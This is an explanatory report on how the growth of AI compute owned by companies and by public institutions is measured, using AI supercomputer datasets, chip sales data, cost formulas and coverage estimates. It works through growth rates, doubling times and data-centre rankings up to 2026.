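# Growth of AI compute investment by private firms and public institutions: how it is measured and what the estimates show

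## What is compared and how growth rates are calculated

AI compute is computing capacity on chips suited to training and running artificial intelligence models. The US government owned the largest AI computing system in 2019, but by 2025 a company owned the largest, and private capacity was growing faster than that of governments, universities and public research bodies. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate that the capacity of leading company systems grew 2.7× a year and that of leading public systems 1.9× a year. A rate of 2.7× means that capacity multiplies by 2.7 every twelve months, which is growth of 170%. Other datasets give different rates, and much of the difference comes from what they count.

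There is no official growth rate because there is little official data. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed the available indicators in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* and found that no country had sufficient data on its own AI computing capacity. Companies often don't disclose what machines they have, so that rivals cannot tell how they compare. Chipmakers do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell. The Top500, a long-running ranking of supercomputers, depends on voluntary submissions.

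Researchers therefore compile the numbers from announcements, company accounts and press reports. Much of this work comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose public databases include *AI Chip Sales*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses Epoch AI's hardware data, and three of its four authors are affiliated with the organisation, so agreement between the paper and Epoch AI's work is weaker confirmation than it looks.

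### Chips, number formats and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic that AI models use, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Pilz and colleagues start from a reference list of hardware. They include a chip that isn't on the list only if it handles the number formats common in AI training, has dedicated units for matrix multiplication, has fast memory, and has been used to train a notable model.

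A chip's speed is the number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second, written FLOP/s, and it depends on the number format. A computer can store a value in 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes the value less precise, but peak speed usually doubles each time the number of bits halves. AI developers trained mostly in 32 bits until the 2010s, moved to 16 late in that decade, and have since been moving to 8. Comparing a 16-bit rating with an 8-bit one can therefore introduce an error of a factor of two.

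To avoid very large numbers, analysts often express a machine's speed in H100-equivalents, which is its rated speed divided by that of one H100 in the same number format. In March 2025, Colossus, the cluster that xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 Nvidia chips with a combined 16-bit rating of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 1.0 × 10¹⁵ per chip. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the largest known public system at the time and had 22% of Colossus's rating, or 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Dividing that by 1.0 × 10¹⁵, the rating of one H100, gives about 44,000 H100-equivalents.

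Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision and Amazon's Trainium2 chip at 1.299 × 10¹⁵. By this measure, one Trainium2 equals 0.66 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had installed about 700,000 Trainium2s at a campus in Indiana by the end of 2025, or roughly 460,000 H100-equivalents.

The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit formats makes little difference for most chips, because they speed up at 8 bits by the same proportion as the H100. Some older chips are exceptions. Google's TPU v4 counts as about 0.14 of an H100 in Epoch AI's 8-bit sales data, while the 16-bit performance shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* imply about 0.27. When older hardware gains no speed from 8-bit arithmetic and newer hardware does, growth looks steeper if measured at 8 bits.

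All these ratings are maximums from specification sheets. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment that AMD's MI300X is less useful than the H100 for large-scale training despite its higher theoretical speed. They also note that Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed but, because of its memory, comes close to it on some inference work (running a finished model). This gap between rated speed and practical performance also affects growth rates. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put one year's growth in 8-bit computing capacity at 2.6×, but growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6×.

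### What to count

Before calculating a growth rate, an analyst must decide whether to measure capacity or money, whether to count everything installed or only a year's purchases, whether to track the largest machines or the total, and whose compute to include.

Computing capacity and spending can grow at very different rates, as they did at OpenAI in 2025. Its computing capacity, as modelled by Epoch AI, rose from about 384,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a factor of 4.5. Its reported spending on cloud computing rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, a factor of 2.4, and the electrical power of the data centres it used rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, a factor of 3.2. Capacity grew faster than spending or power because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. Some of the difference also arises because the spending figure is a total for the whole year, whereas the power and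 capacity figures are levels on 31 December.

Growth in compute can be measured as growth in a stock or a flow. The stock is all the capacity installed on a given date, and the flow is what buyers add through purchases over a period. Budgets, sales records and company accounts mostly record flows, while a list of operating machines records a stock. The two can grow at quite different rates, even for the same buyer.

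Leading systems are the largest machines of their time, and they may grow at a different rate from total computing power. Epoch AI calculates that the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. This difference matters when comparing sectors, because a government that puts its whole budget into one flagship machine can stay fairly close to the leaders while companies build dozens of large clusters. A trend line through the leading systems would miss most of that expansion.

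The owner, funder and user of compute can be three different parties. When a university rents cloud time with a government grant, a company owns the hardware, the government pays and academics use it. Owners and users can also differ within the private sector. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, xAI's successor, as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, and cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic run on.

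Pilz and colleagues classify systems mainly by owner. A system is private if a company owns it and public if a government body or university does. It is mixed if both sectors share ownership, or if a private project got more than 25% of its funding from a government, and mixed systems are left out of the growth comparison. The scheme does not record public use of private machines, so slow growth in publicly owned compute does not establish that public researchers' access grew equally slowly.

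### Growth factors, trend lines and doubling times

The simplest growth rate needs only two observations. If capacity was C₁ at time t₁ and C₂ at time t₂, with time in years, the annual growth factor is

g = (C₂ / C₁)^(1 / (t₂ − t₁))

The weakness of this method is that the result depends entirely on two observations. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the leading AI supercomputer in January 2019, and Colossus, with over 50 times its performance, led in March 2025. A fiftyfold rise over 6.2 years is 50^(1/6.2), or about 1.9× a year. (The match with the growth rate of public systems is a coincidence.) Pilz and colleagues get 2.5× when they use all 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they first came online. Summit dates from 2018, and several machines from 2017 and 2018 were far above the later trend, so starting from Summit gives a lower growth rate.

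Using all the points means fitting a line. Capacity that multiplies by a constant factor each year traces a curve that gets ever steeper, but its logarithm rises by the same amount each year. Researchers therefore plot the natural logarithm of each system's capacity against the date it came online and fit a straight line:

ln C = a + b·t

The usual method, least squares, finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The annual growth factor is g = e^b, where b is the slope, so a slope of 0.99 means growth of 2.7× a year and a slope of 0.64 means 1.9×.

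The doubling time follows from asking when g^T equals 2:

T = ln 2 / ln g

Private capacity growing 2.7× per year doubles in 0.693 / 0.993 = 0.70 years, or about 8.4 months. Public capacity growing 1.9× per year doubles in 0.693 / 0.642 = 1.08 years, or about 13 months. At these rates, the ratio of private to public capacity grows 2.7 / 1.9 ≈ 1.42× per year, so it doubles in about two years and increases about eightfold in six.

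A straight line also assumes steady growth, which AI compute has not had. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of capacity grew roughly 6× a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Its earlier estimate was that total capacity had grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. The 3.3× and 2.5× figures may well come from the same sales records, but they start in different years, and the first measures total capacity (stock) while the second measures quarterly additions (flow).

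### From spending to compute

Spending and compute are linked by an identity. The compute a buyer gets in a year equals the money spent times the performance each dollar buys:

compute bought = spending × performance per dollar

The compute a buyer gets equals spending times compute per dollar, so the growth factors of the two also multiply. Suppose a buyer spends $100 million in one year, at one unit of compute per million dollars, and gets 100 units. The next year it spends $170 million at 1.45 units per million and gets 246.5 units, about 2.5× as many. Adding the percentages (70 plus 45) would give 2.15×, which is too low.

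Those invented numbers are close to the real ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, have raised capital expenditure by about 70% a year. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold rose 45% a year between 2023 and 2025 in current dollars, or 49% after removing inflation. Because the spending figure is in current dollars, it has to be combined with the 45% figure; using 49% would count inflation as extra compute. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.45 gives about 2.5× a year, which matches the growth in chip sales since 2024. The match is partly luck, because capital expenditure also pays for buildings and power equipment, and the periods differ.

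The identity also holds for individual machines. Pilz and colleagues find that the hardware cost of leading company systems grew 2.06× a year and their performance per dollar grew 1.33×. The product is 2.74×, close to the 2.69× they measure directly. A small difference is expected because they fitted each trend separately.

If the compute a dollar buys grows 45% a year, a government with a flat budget still buys 1.45 times as much compute each year. Growth of 1.9× in public capacity is therefore compatible with quite modest growth in public spending, and neither growth rate can be calculated from the other without price data.

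### Why stock and purchases grow at different rates

The stock at the end of a year is the previous year's stock plus purchases minus retirements. In the invented series below, a company and a ministry make the same purchases each year, retire nothing, and differ only in their starting stock.

| Year | Purchases by each | Growth in purchases | Company's stock | Growth | Ministry's stock | Growth |
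|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 10 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 20 | – | 30 | 3.0× | 120 | 1.2× |
| 2 | 40 | 2.0× | 70 | 2.3× | 160 | 1.3× |
| 3 | 80 | 2.0× | 150 | 2.1× | 240 | 1.5× |
| 4 | 160 | 2.0× | 310 | 2.1× | 400 | 1.7× |
| 5 | 160 | 1.0× | 470 | 1.5× | 560 | 1.4× |

The company and the ministry buy the same amount, but the company's stock grows faster for four years because the ministry started with more. If purchases kept doubling, both stocks would eventually double each year too. In year 5, purchases stop growing, but both stocks still rise by 40 to 50%. Comparing one sector's stock growth with the other's purchase growth could produce almost any gap between them.

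Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed grew 2.7×. Its sales database does not subtract retired chips. This has little effect on the total when the stock triples every year, because old chips soon become a small share of it. The same omission would inflate the total more for a slowly growing public stock, where old machines make up a larger share.

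Chips also start running some time after they are sold. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running by then, and if it takes two, about 12 million. A constant delay lowers working capacity at any date but does not change the growth rate of a steady exponential, because it only shifts the curve later in time. If the delay lengthens, working capacity grows more slowly.

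### What a 90% confidence interval covers

Growth estimates usually come with a 90% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the data determine the slope of the fitted line. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% annual growth in performance per dollar has an interval of 36% to 66%, equivalent to doubling times of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The analysts calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means they drew random samples from the observed data with replacement, refitted the line to each sample and measured how much the slopes varied. The slopes varied a lot because the data covered only 12 quarters, and progress was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then very fast.

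Some published intervals describe uncertainty about a level on one date, not about a fitted trend. For example, Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. The range comes from the distributions the modellers assumed for unknown inputs, such as the delay between sale and installation.

An interval around a slope does not account for machines missing from the data, so it would be just as narrow whether or not the omissions bias the growth rate. If a dataset always contains 15% of the true total, its growth rate is correct even though its total is far too low. But if its coverage of company machines fell from 20% to 10% over six years, the measured annual growth factor would be 0.89 times the true one, and true growth of 3.0× a year would be recorded as 2.7×.

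The calculation also treats every ownership label as certain. Reclassifying one very large, partly state-funded machine from mixed to public would change the public slope, possibly to a value outside the interval around the original slope.

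## Counts of individual AI supercomputers

A direct way to compare the two sectors is to list their supercomputers, record who owns each one and add up the speeds. The oldest such list is the Top500, which has ranked the world's supercomputers since 1993. It works well for government laboratories but poorly for AI companies, so Pilz and colleagues compiled their own list.

### The Top500 list

The Top500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, a benchmark called LINPACK. Entry is voluntary, and running the benchmark takes a cloud company's machine and engineers away from paying work. Companies that want to publicize a new system sometimes write a blog post instead, usually with only a vague account of how many such systems they have. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions.

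Even for machines on the list, 64-bit speed is a poor guide to AI performance. Microsoft's Eagle scores 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on LINPACK, 27% more than the 4.4 × 10¹⁷ scored by Fugaku, at the Japanese public research institute Riken. But Fugaku has no AI chips, and at 8-bit precision Eagle's rating of 2.9 × 10¹⁹ is nearly seven times Fugaku's 4.3 × 10¹⁸. Few owners have adopted the benchmarks that are closer to AI work.

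For long-run growth, Pilz and colleagues cite Benhari and colleagues (2024), who found that the speed of the top machine doubled every 1.87 years between 1994 and 2023, or grew 1.45× a year. That rate looks too low for the whole period, because the top speed in the Top500's own lists rose from about 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s in November 1994 to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ in November 2023, or 1.7× a year. Growth of about 1.4× a year fits only the decade after 2013.

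Both rates are well below the 2.5× a year that Pilz and colleagues measure for leading AI machines. They attribute the difference partly to AI chips, which improved faster than the general-purpose processors in traditional supercomputers, and partly to budgets, which grew quickly at companies but slowly for the government projects that shaped the Top500. The Top500 rate is therefore a rough baseline for publicly funded supercomputing, but it can't be used to measure private growth because the list omits most private machines.

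### How Pilz and colleagues built their dataset

Pilz and colleagues count the AI chips on one contiguous campus as a single AI supercomputer. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both spread training runs over several campuses, so they considered counting any set of chips that can train a large model together, regardless of distance. They kept the one-campus limit because public reports almost never describe the network links between sites.

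A machine qualifies only if its speed is at least 1% of that of the fastest AI supercomputer then operating. Speed here means the machine's highest rating at 32-, 16- or 8-bit precision. The threshold rises as the fastest machine gets faster. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025, so a university cluster of 1,500 H100s would have qualified in the summer of 2024 but not the following spring. If public bodies buy more small clusters than companies do, the rising threshold lowers the recorded public share over time.

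To find the machines, the team ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster". They searched one 12-day window at a time, from January 2019 to March 2025, and took the top 10 to 30 results for each phrase. They also searched country by country for each year. The results covered more than 20,000 websites. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract cluster names and chip counts from the text. Merging duplicates left about 2,500 candidates, which the team checked by hand. A member of Epoch AI's staff did a further check of more than 500 key systems.

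Besides searching, the team took machines with AI chips from the Top500 and calculated each machine's chip count by dividing the reported accelerator cores by the cores per chip. They also used Epoch AI's records of notable AI models, industry benchmark results and a marketplace for renting chips. Two Chinese-language analysts looked for machines in China and Hong Kong. The team withheld the analysts' method because some Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had later removed the information or begun to carry malware.

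This produced 825 entries, many of them unsuitable for measuring growth. The team removed:

- 99 that failed the criteria, 85 of them because they were too small
- 92 possible duplicates
- 36 that might not be a single cluster
- 15 whose existence was too doubtful
- 113 that were not yet operating

Of the remaining 470 systems, 389 started up in 2019 or later. The excluded planned systems would have added about 920,000 H100s, more than the 830,000 H100s and similar H200s in all the operating machines combined.

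The share calculations use all 470 machines, and the main growth rates use the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating. For most machines, the recorded start date is the date of the first public report, which Pilz and colleagues expect to be a few weeks to a few months late. If the delay differed between companies and laboratories, it could shift one sector's trend line relative to the other's, but the shift would be small over a six-year period.

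### Growth of the leading machines

Government machines were the largest AI supercomputers for much longer than the current gap suggests. The table lists the largest machine at several dates, with performance at 16-bit precision and costs in 2025 dollars.

| Date | Largest machine | Owner | FLOP/s | AI chips | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | Public | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ | 28,000 | $200 million |
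| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Public | 5.95 × 10¹⁸ | 108,000 | Unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier | Public | 1.44 × 10¹⁹ | 38,000 | $600 million |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | Private | 2.43 × 10¹⁹ | 25,000 | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | Private | 1.98 × 10²⁰ | 200,000 | $7 billion |

Frontier, at Oak Ridge, was still the leading AI supercomputer in June 2023. A year later a Meta machine led, but it was only 1.7 times as fast. Colossus then raised the record eightfold in nine months. Public supercomputers also kept improving. El Capitan, at 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, is faster than the Meta machine that led in June 2024, and it looks small mainly in comparison with Colossus.

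The regressions depend less on one machine. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues report growth of 2.7× a year for leading private machines (90% confidence interval 2.5 to 2.9) and 1.9× for leading public ones (1.6 to 2.2). The intervals do not overlap. If both sectors' leading machines had grown at the same rate, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.022). This is fairly strong evidence that the growth rates differed between sectors for the machines on the list.

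Separating growth in the number of chips from growth in chip quality shows where the gap comes from. The figures below are annual growth factors, with 90% intervals in brackets, and use each machine's fastest available number format.

| | Leading private machines | Leading public machines |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.83× (1.65–2.03) | 1.11× (0.89–1.38) |
| Performance per chip | 1.65× (1.55–1.76) | 1.75× (1.45–2.11) |
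| Hardware cost | 2.05× (1.86–2.26) | 1.38× (1.20–1.58) |

Public laboratories got better chips about as quickly as companies did, but didn't buy many more of them. The interval for the growth factor of public chip numbers includes 1.0, so leading public machines may not have gained any chips between 2019 and 2025, and nearly all their growth in performance may have come from better hardware.

Sunway OceanLight's 108,000 processors work mainly as general-purpose processors, and Pilz and colleagues were unsure whether to count them as AI chips. They included the machine because the processors support 16-bit arithmetic and its total speed put it in the top ten. Including so many slow chips in 2021 makes the number of chips in public supercomputers appear to grow more slowly afterwards, and performance per chip appear to grow faster.

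The gap between private and public growth also depends on the number format. When 8-bit performance is counted, multiplying growth in chip numbers by growth in performance per chip gives about 3.0× a year for private machines and 1.9× for public ones. The public rate is about the same as at 16 bits, but the private rate is higher than the 16-bit figure of 2.7× because companies moved to chips with fast 8-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues still prefer 16 bits for their main results, because developers did not widely use 8-bit training in the early 2020s and counting it would overstate what those machines could do in practice.

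### Sector totals and shares

Pilz and colleagues also add up all the machines in each sector. By their count, companies' share of the total rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

Epoch AI made a similar calculation with a slightly later version of the data. For each day from the start of 2019, it added up the 16-bit speed of every cluster launched by then, 427 clusters in all by May 2025. Total private capacity grew 2.7× a year and total public capacity 1.8×. The shares in May 2025 were:

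| Sector | Share of total | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 80% | 69–87% |
| Mixed | 11% | 5–18% |
| Public | 9% | 5–16% |

Private capacity grows 2.7× a year on both measures. This is surprising, because companies have built dozens of clusters besides their flagships, which should make the private total grow faster than the largest private machines. One likely reason is that companies announce their biggest machines and say little about the others. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of global AI supercomputer capacity, and the world's total stock of AI compute has grown faster than 2.7× a year since 2022. The private total is therefore probably the least reliable of the four growth rates.

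The growth rates and the shares come from the same machines, so they should agree. Suppose private and public capacity start 2019 at 40 and 60 and grow at 2.7× and 1.8× a year for 6.2 years, to March 2025. The ratio of private to public capacity is then

(40 / 60) × (2.7 / 1.8)^6.2 ≈ 8.2

which gives companies about 89% of the two sectors' combined capacity. The reported split of 80 to 15 is a ratio of only 5.3. To get there from 40 to 60, private capacity has to gain on public capacity by about 1.4× a year, when the two growth rates imply 1.5×.

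Mixed ownership accounts for part of the difference. The 89% is a share of private and public capacity alone, while the reported 80% is a share of a total that includes mixed machines. Excluding mixed machines from Epoch AI's May 2025 figures gives companies 80 out of 89, or 90%, and a relative gain of 1.5× a year, so Epoch AI's shares and growth rates are consistent. The same calculation for the 80 to 15 split gives only 84%. The remaining difference is in the public share, which is 15% in one set of figures and 9% in the other.

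New entries, changed labels, rounding and the treatment of replaced machines could all contribute to that. Pilz and colleagues stop counting a machine once an upgraded version of it appears, while Epoch AI describes a running total of everything launched. The data also include so few machines that adding one large one can move a share by several percentage points. The 15% figure is still within Epoch AI's interval.

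How to classify the mixed public-private machines is partly a matter of judgement. Counting them all as public, the choice most generous to the public side, gives a May 2025 split of 80% private to 20% public. On that count, the split started at 40% private to 60% public, and the ratio of private to public capacity grew by about 1.3× a year. Other classifications would change the size of the gap but not remove it.

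### How the cost estimates work

Most owners don't publish what they paid for a machine. Where there is no reported cost, Pilz and colleagues estimate it:

hardware cost = number of chips × price per chip × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The chip price is the latest one known from before the machine started operating. The factor of 1.64, an average for three generations of Nvidia hardware, covers the rest of each server. The factor of 1.23 adds the network between servers, which makes up about 19% of the final cost. The last factor takes off 15% because large buyers negotiate discounts. Together, the three factors multiply the chip price by 1.71. The result excludes the building, electricity and maintenance.

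The $7 billion estimate for Colossus equals $35,000 per chip, which implies a price of about $20,000 for the chip itself. Pilz and colleagues think the true cost of a machine is within a factor of about three of their estimate in 90% of cases. For Colossus, that range is roughly $2.3 billion to $21 billion. Prices are the main difficulty, because most suppliers publish no wholesale prices and retail prices vary with demand. Google doesn't sell its TPUs to other companies, so the team infers their price from Nvidia chips with similar specifications.

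Errors in the cost figures distort comparisons between the public and private sectors because they don't affect both equally. Most of the reported costs come from public projects, while the costs of private machines are usually estimated with the formula. Public buyers also get unusually good terms. According to trade press reports that Pilz and colleagues cite, Oak Ridge got close to 50% off the chips in Summit, and industrial buyers have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much as the national laboratories.

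Comparing supercomputers by cost exaggerates the private lead in hardware. El Capitan cost about $600 million, or roughly $14,000 per H100-equivalent, which is well under half the figure for Colossus. Colossus therefore cost twelve times as much as El Capitan, although it is only 4.5 times as fast. If a company had paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for El Capitan's hardware, El Capitan would have cost $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion, and the cost of Colossus would have been six to eight times that.

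Discounts affect growth rates only if they change. The largest companies now seem to get good terms too, since analysts at Citi implied that Microsoft got 33% off. If company discounts have grown beyond the assumed 15%, private spending has grown more slowly than the formula suggests. Even so, private hardware costs probably still grew faster than public ones, which rose 1.38× a year compared with an estimated 2.05× for private costs. To close that gap over six years, the overstatement of private costs would have to be about ten times larger at the end than at the start.

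### The largest machines of 2026

Researchers now estimate the size of the largest private machines mostly from external evidence. Pilz and colleagues usually started with the number of chips and worked out how much power the chips would need. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes working from power to chips instead. Analysts identify a site in satellite images, count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. That gives the electrical power available to the computers, called IT power. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server, gives the number of chips. If the type of chip is unknown, analysts infer it from the owner's recent purchases.

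The method can produce large errors when analysts misread a picture. They once estimated the power of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of its size, because they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another. They look for several sources where they can. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of the total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and they settled on 147. They expect about 80% of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

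All five of the largest sites in Epoch AI's database belong to companies.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

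The ranking is not very certain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, puts New Carlisle first and gives Colossus 2 946 megawatts. The database lists 300 megawatts more for Colossus 2, which could reflect new equipment or a revised estimate, and the difference is within the usual margin of error. New Carlisle also ranks lower by compute than by power because it gets less computing speed from each watt than the other sites do.

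Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trends from Colossus and forecast that the leading machine in June 2026 would have 500,000 H100-equivalents and $14 billion of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus became the leading machine on 28 May 2026 with 760,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than forecast.

Part of that miss comes from the forecast's arithmetic. Colossus was the leading supercomputer in March 2025, fifteen months before June 2026, but the published figures correspond to only one year of growth. The middle column below applies the same growth rates over the full fifteen months.

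| | Published forecast | Same trends over 15 months | Prometheus, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 640,000 | 760,000 |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | $16 billion | $17 billion |
| Power, including cooling | 600 MW | 690 MW | 800 MW |

The cost and power figures for Prometheus in this table are approximate. They were calculated by scaling its IT power to its size in May, then applying Epoch AI's standard figures of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and network equipment and a 20% allowance for cooling and other overheads. The forecast uses 16-bit performance ratings and Epoch AI uses 8-bit ones, but this makes little difference for recent Nvidia chips.

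With the dates corrected, the trend forecasts well. Epoch AI expects its figures for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, so 640,000 and 760,000 are not clearly different. The forecast used the growth rate for leading machines of all owners, but the rate for privately owned machines would have given about 690,000.

Checking the forecast on one date is still a weak test, because the record rises in jumps. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 1 July 2026, so a test a month later could have found the forecast too low by more than half. Epoch AI estimates that the record has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, based on ten observations. When its analysts randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, 90% of the fitted rates fell between 2.3× and 5.1×. That range includes the 2.7× from the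 earlier data, so it is too early to say that growth at the private frontier has sped up.

The 2026 sites are also defined more loosely than the machines Pilz and colleagues counted. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Prometheus occupies more than one site around New Albany, Ohio, and might not count as a single machine under the older definition. New Carlisle, which had an estimated 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, would still have exceeded the published forecast.

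A wider definition changes the ranking again. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* discusses a list whose top two entries are groups of Google campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, and Columbus, Ohio. Both groups handle ordinary cloud work as well as AI. Epoch AI's separate estimates for Google's Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs sites add up to about 380,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, only half the size of Prometheus.

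The data on public machines are older. *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a dataset last updated in September 2025, lists El Capitan as the largest known public machine as of May 2025. The dataset also includes an anonymised Chinese public machine that may be larger, with around 200,000 chips but no speed rating.

Colossus 2 is more than thirty times as fast as the largest public supercomputer, if that is still El Capitan. In March 2025, Colossus was 4.5 times as fast as El Capitan. If the largest public machine's performance grew 1.9× a year from El Capitan's, it would reach about 135,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026, and Colossus 2 would still be eleven times as fast.

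## Coverage and ownership errors in the supercomputer counts

The dataset behind these growth rates contains only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The missing machines distort the growth rate if the proportion missed changes over time, and they distort the private share if that proportion differs between the private and public sectors. Both probably happen to some degree. Some machines are also hard to classify as public or private, because governments own or subsidise some of the companies that build them.

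### How much the dataset captures

Pilz and colleagues estimated their dataset's coverage by comparing it with four outside sources. The broadest comparison is with chip production. The table shows roughly how many chips of each type manufacturers had made by the end of 2024, according to press and analyst reports, and how many are in the dataset's operating machines.

| Chip | Estimated production | In the dataset | Coverage |
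|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–13% |

The production figures are rough. The upper H100 figure assumes that Nvidia made a million a quarter in 2024, and the TPU figure assumes that Google made two million in 2024, as it reportedly did in 2023. The published H100 percentages are also slightly higher than the 18–33% calculated from the chip counts beside them. These errors are too small to explain the difference between H100s and TPUs. Nvidia and AMD publicise large installations to attract customers, while Google runs its TPUs in its own data centres and has little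 reason to describe them.

The total counts every chip equally, although a TPU v4 has about 27% of an H100's 16-bit speed. Weighting the chips by speed raises coverage to roughly 14–21%, if the average TPU was about as fast as a v4. True coverage is lower than that, because the total omits the chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, for which Pilz and colleagues found no trustworthy production figures.

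Coverage also varies widely between companies. This comparison uses public reports of how many chips each company had at the end of 2024, mostly H100s and similar Nvidia models.

| Company | Reported chips | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 23–33% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
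| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

Together the eight companies come to 14–16%. Some of the reported holdings are inferred. The Microsoft range, for example, is based on an analyst's guess that Microsoft provided 19% of Nvidia's revenue. The lower CoreWeave percentage is the published one, apparently calculated by dividing by all 250,000 of the company's GPUs. For Amazon, Pilz and colleagues give 10% in their summary and 0% in their detailed comparison. The difference is probably due to a 20,000-chip Amazon entry that they left out of the analysis because the chips might be at several sites.

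Pilz and colleagues compared their total for China with an estimate of national 16-bit capacity by the market research firm IDC. Their total was between 10% and 20% of IDC's at the end of each year from 2020 to 2024. Some of the capacity IDC counted would be in clusters too small for the dataset, so the dataset probably covers a somewhat higher share of China's AI supercomputer capacity.

The last comparison checks the dataset against the 25 largest known AI training runs as of March 2025. Twelve match a machine in the dataset. For three of those, the only evidence that the machine exists is the report of the training run, and for another three, nobody has confirmed that the developer used the matching machine. Three of the twelve are Llama models that Meta trained on the same pair of clusters, so there are fewer machines than matches. Even so, a match rate of about half suggests that the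 dataset captures the largest machines much better than it captures total capacity. The growth rates for leading machines are therefore more reliable than those for sector totals.

None of these comparisons measures public-sector coverage separately. Pilz and colleagues expect it to be much better than coverage of companies, because governments are more open about their projects. The AMD figures support this expectation. El Capitan alone accounts for about 44,500 of the 72,000 MI300 chips in the dataset, and without it coverage of that chip falls from 18% to about 8%. But El Capitan is the most famous public machine of its time, and smaller university clusters are easier to miss. The OECD's finding that no country had sufficient data on its own AI capacity is another reason not to assume public coverage is complete.

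### How unequal coverage distorts the private share

Dividing each sector's recorded capacity by its coverage gives its true capacity, so

true private-to-public ratio = recorded ratio × (public coverage / private coverage)

Suppose the dataset contains 10% of private capacity and, as an illustrative assumption, 80% of public capacity. The recorded private-to-public split of 80 to 15 then becomes 800 (80 / 0.10) to 18.75 (15 / 0.80), and companies own about 98% of the two sectors' combined capacity. Their share would be 84% if coverage were equal, and about 96% if public coverage were only 40%.

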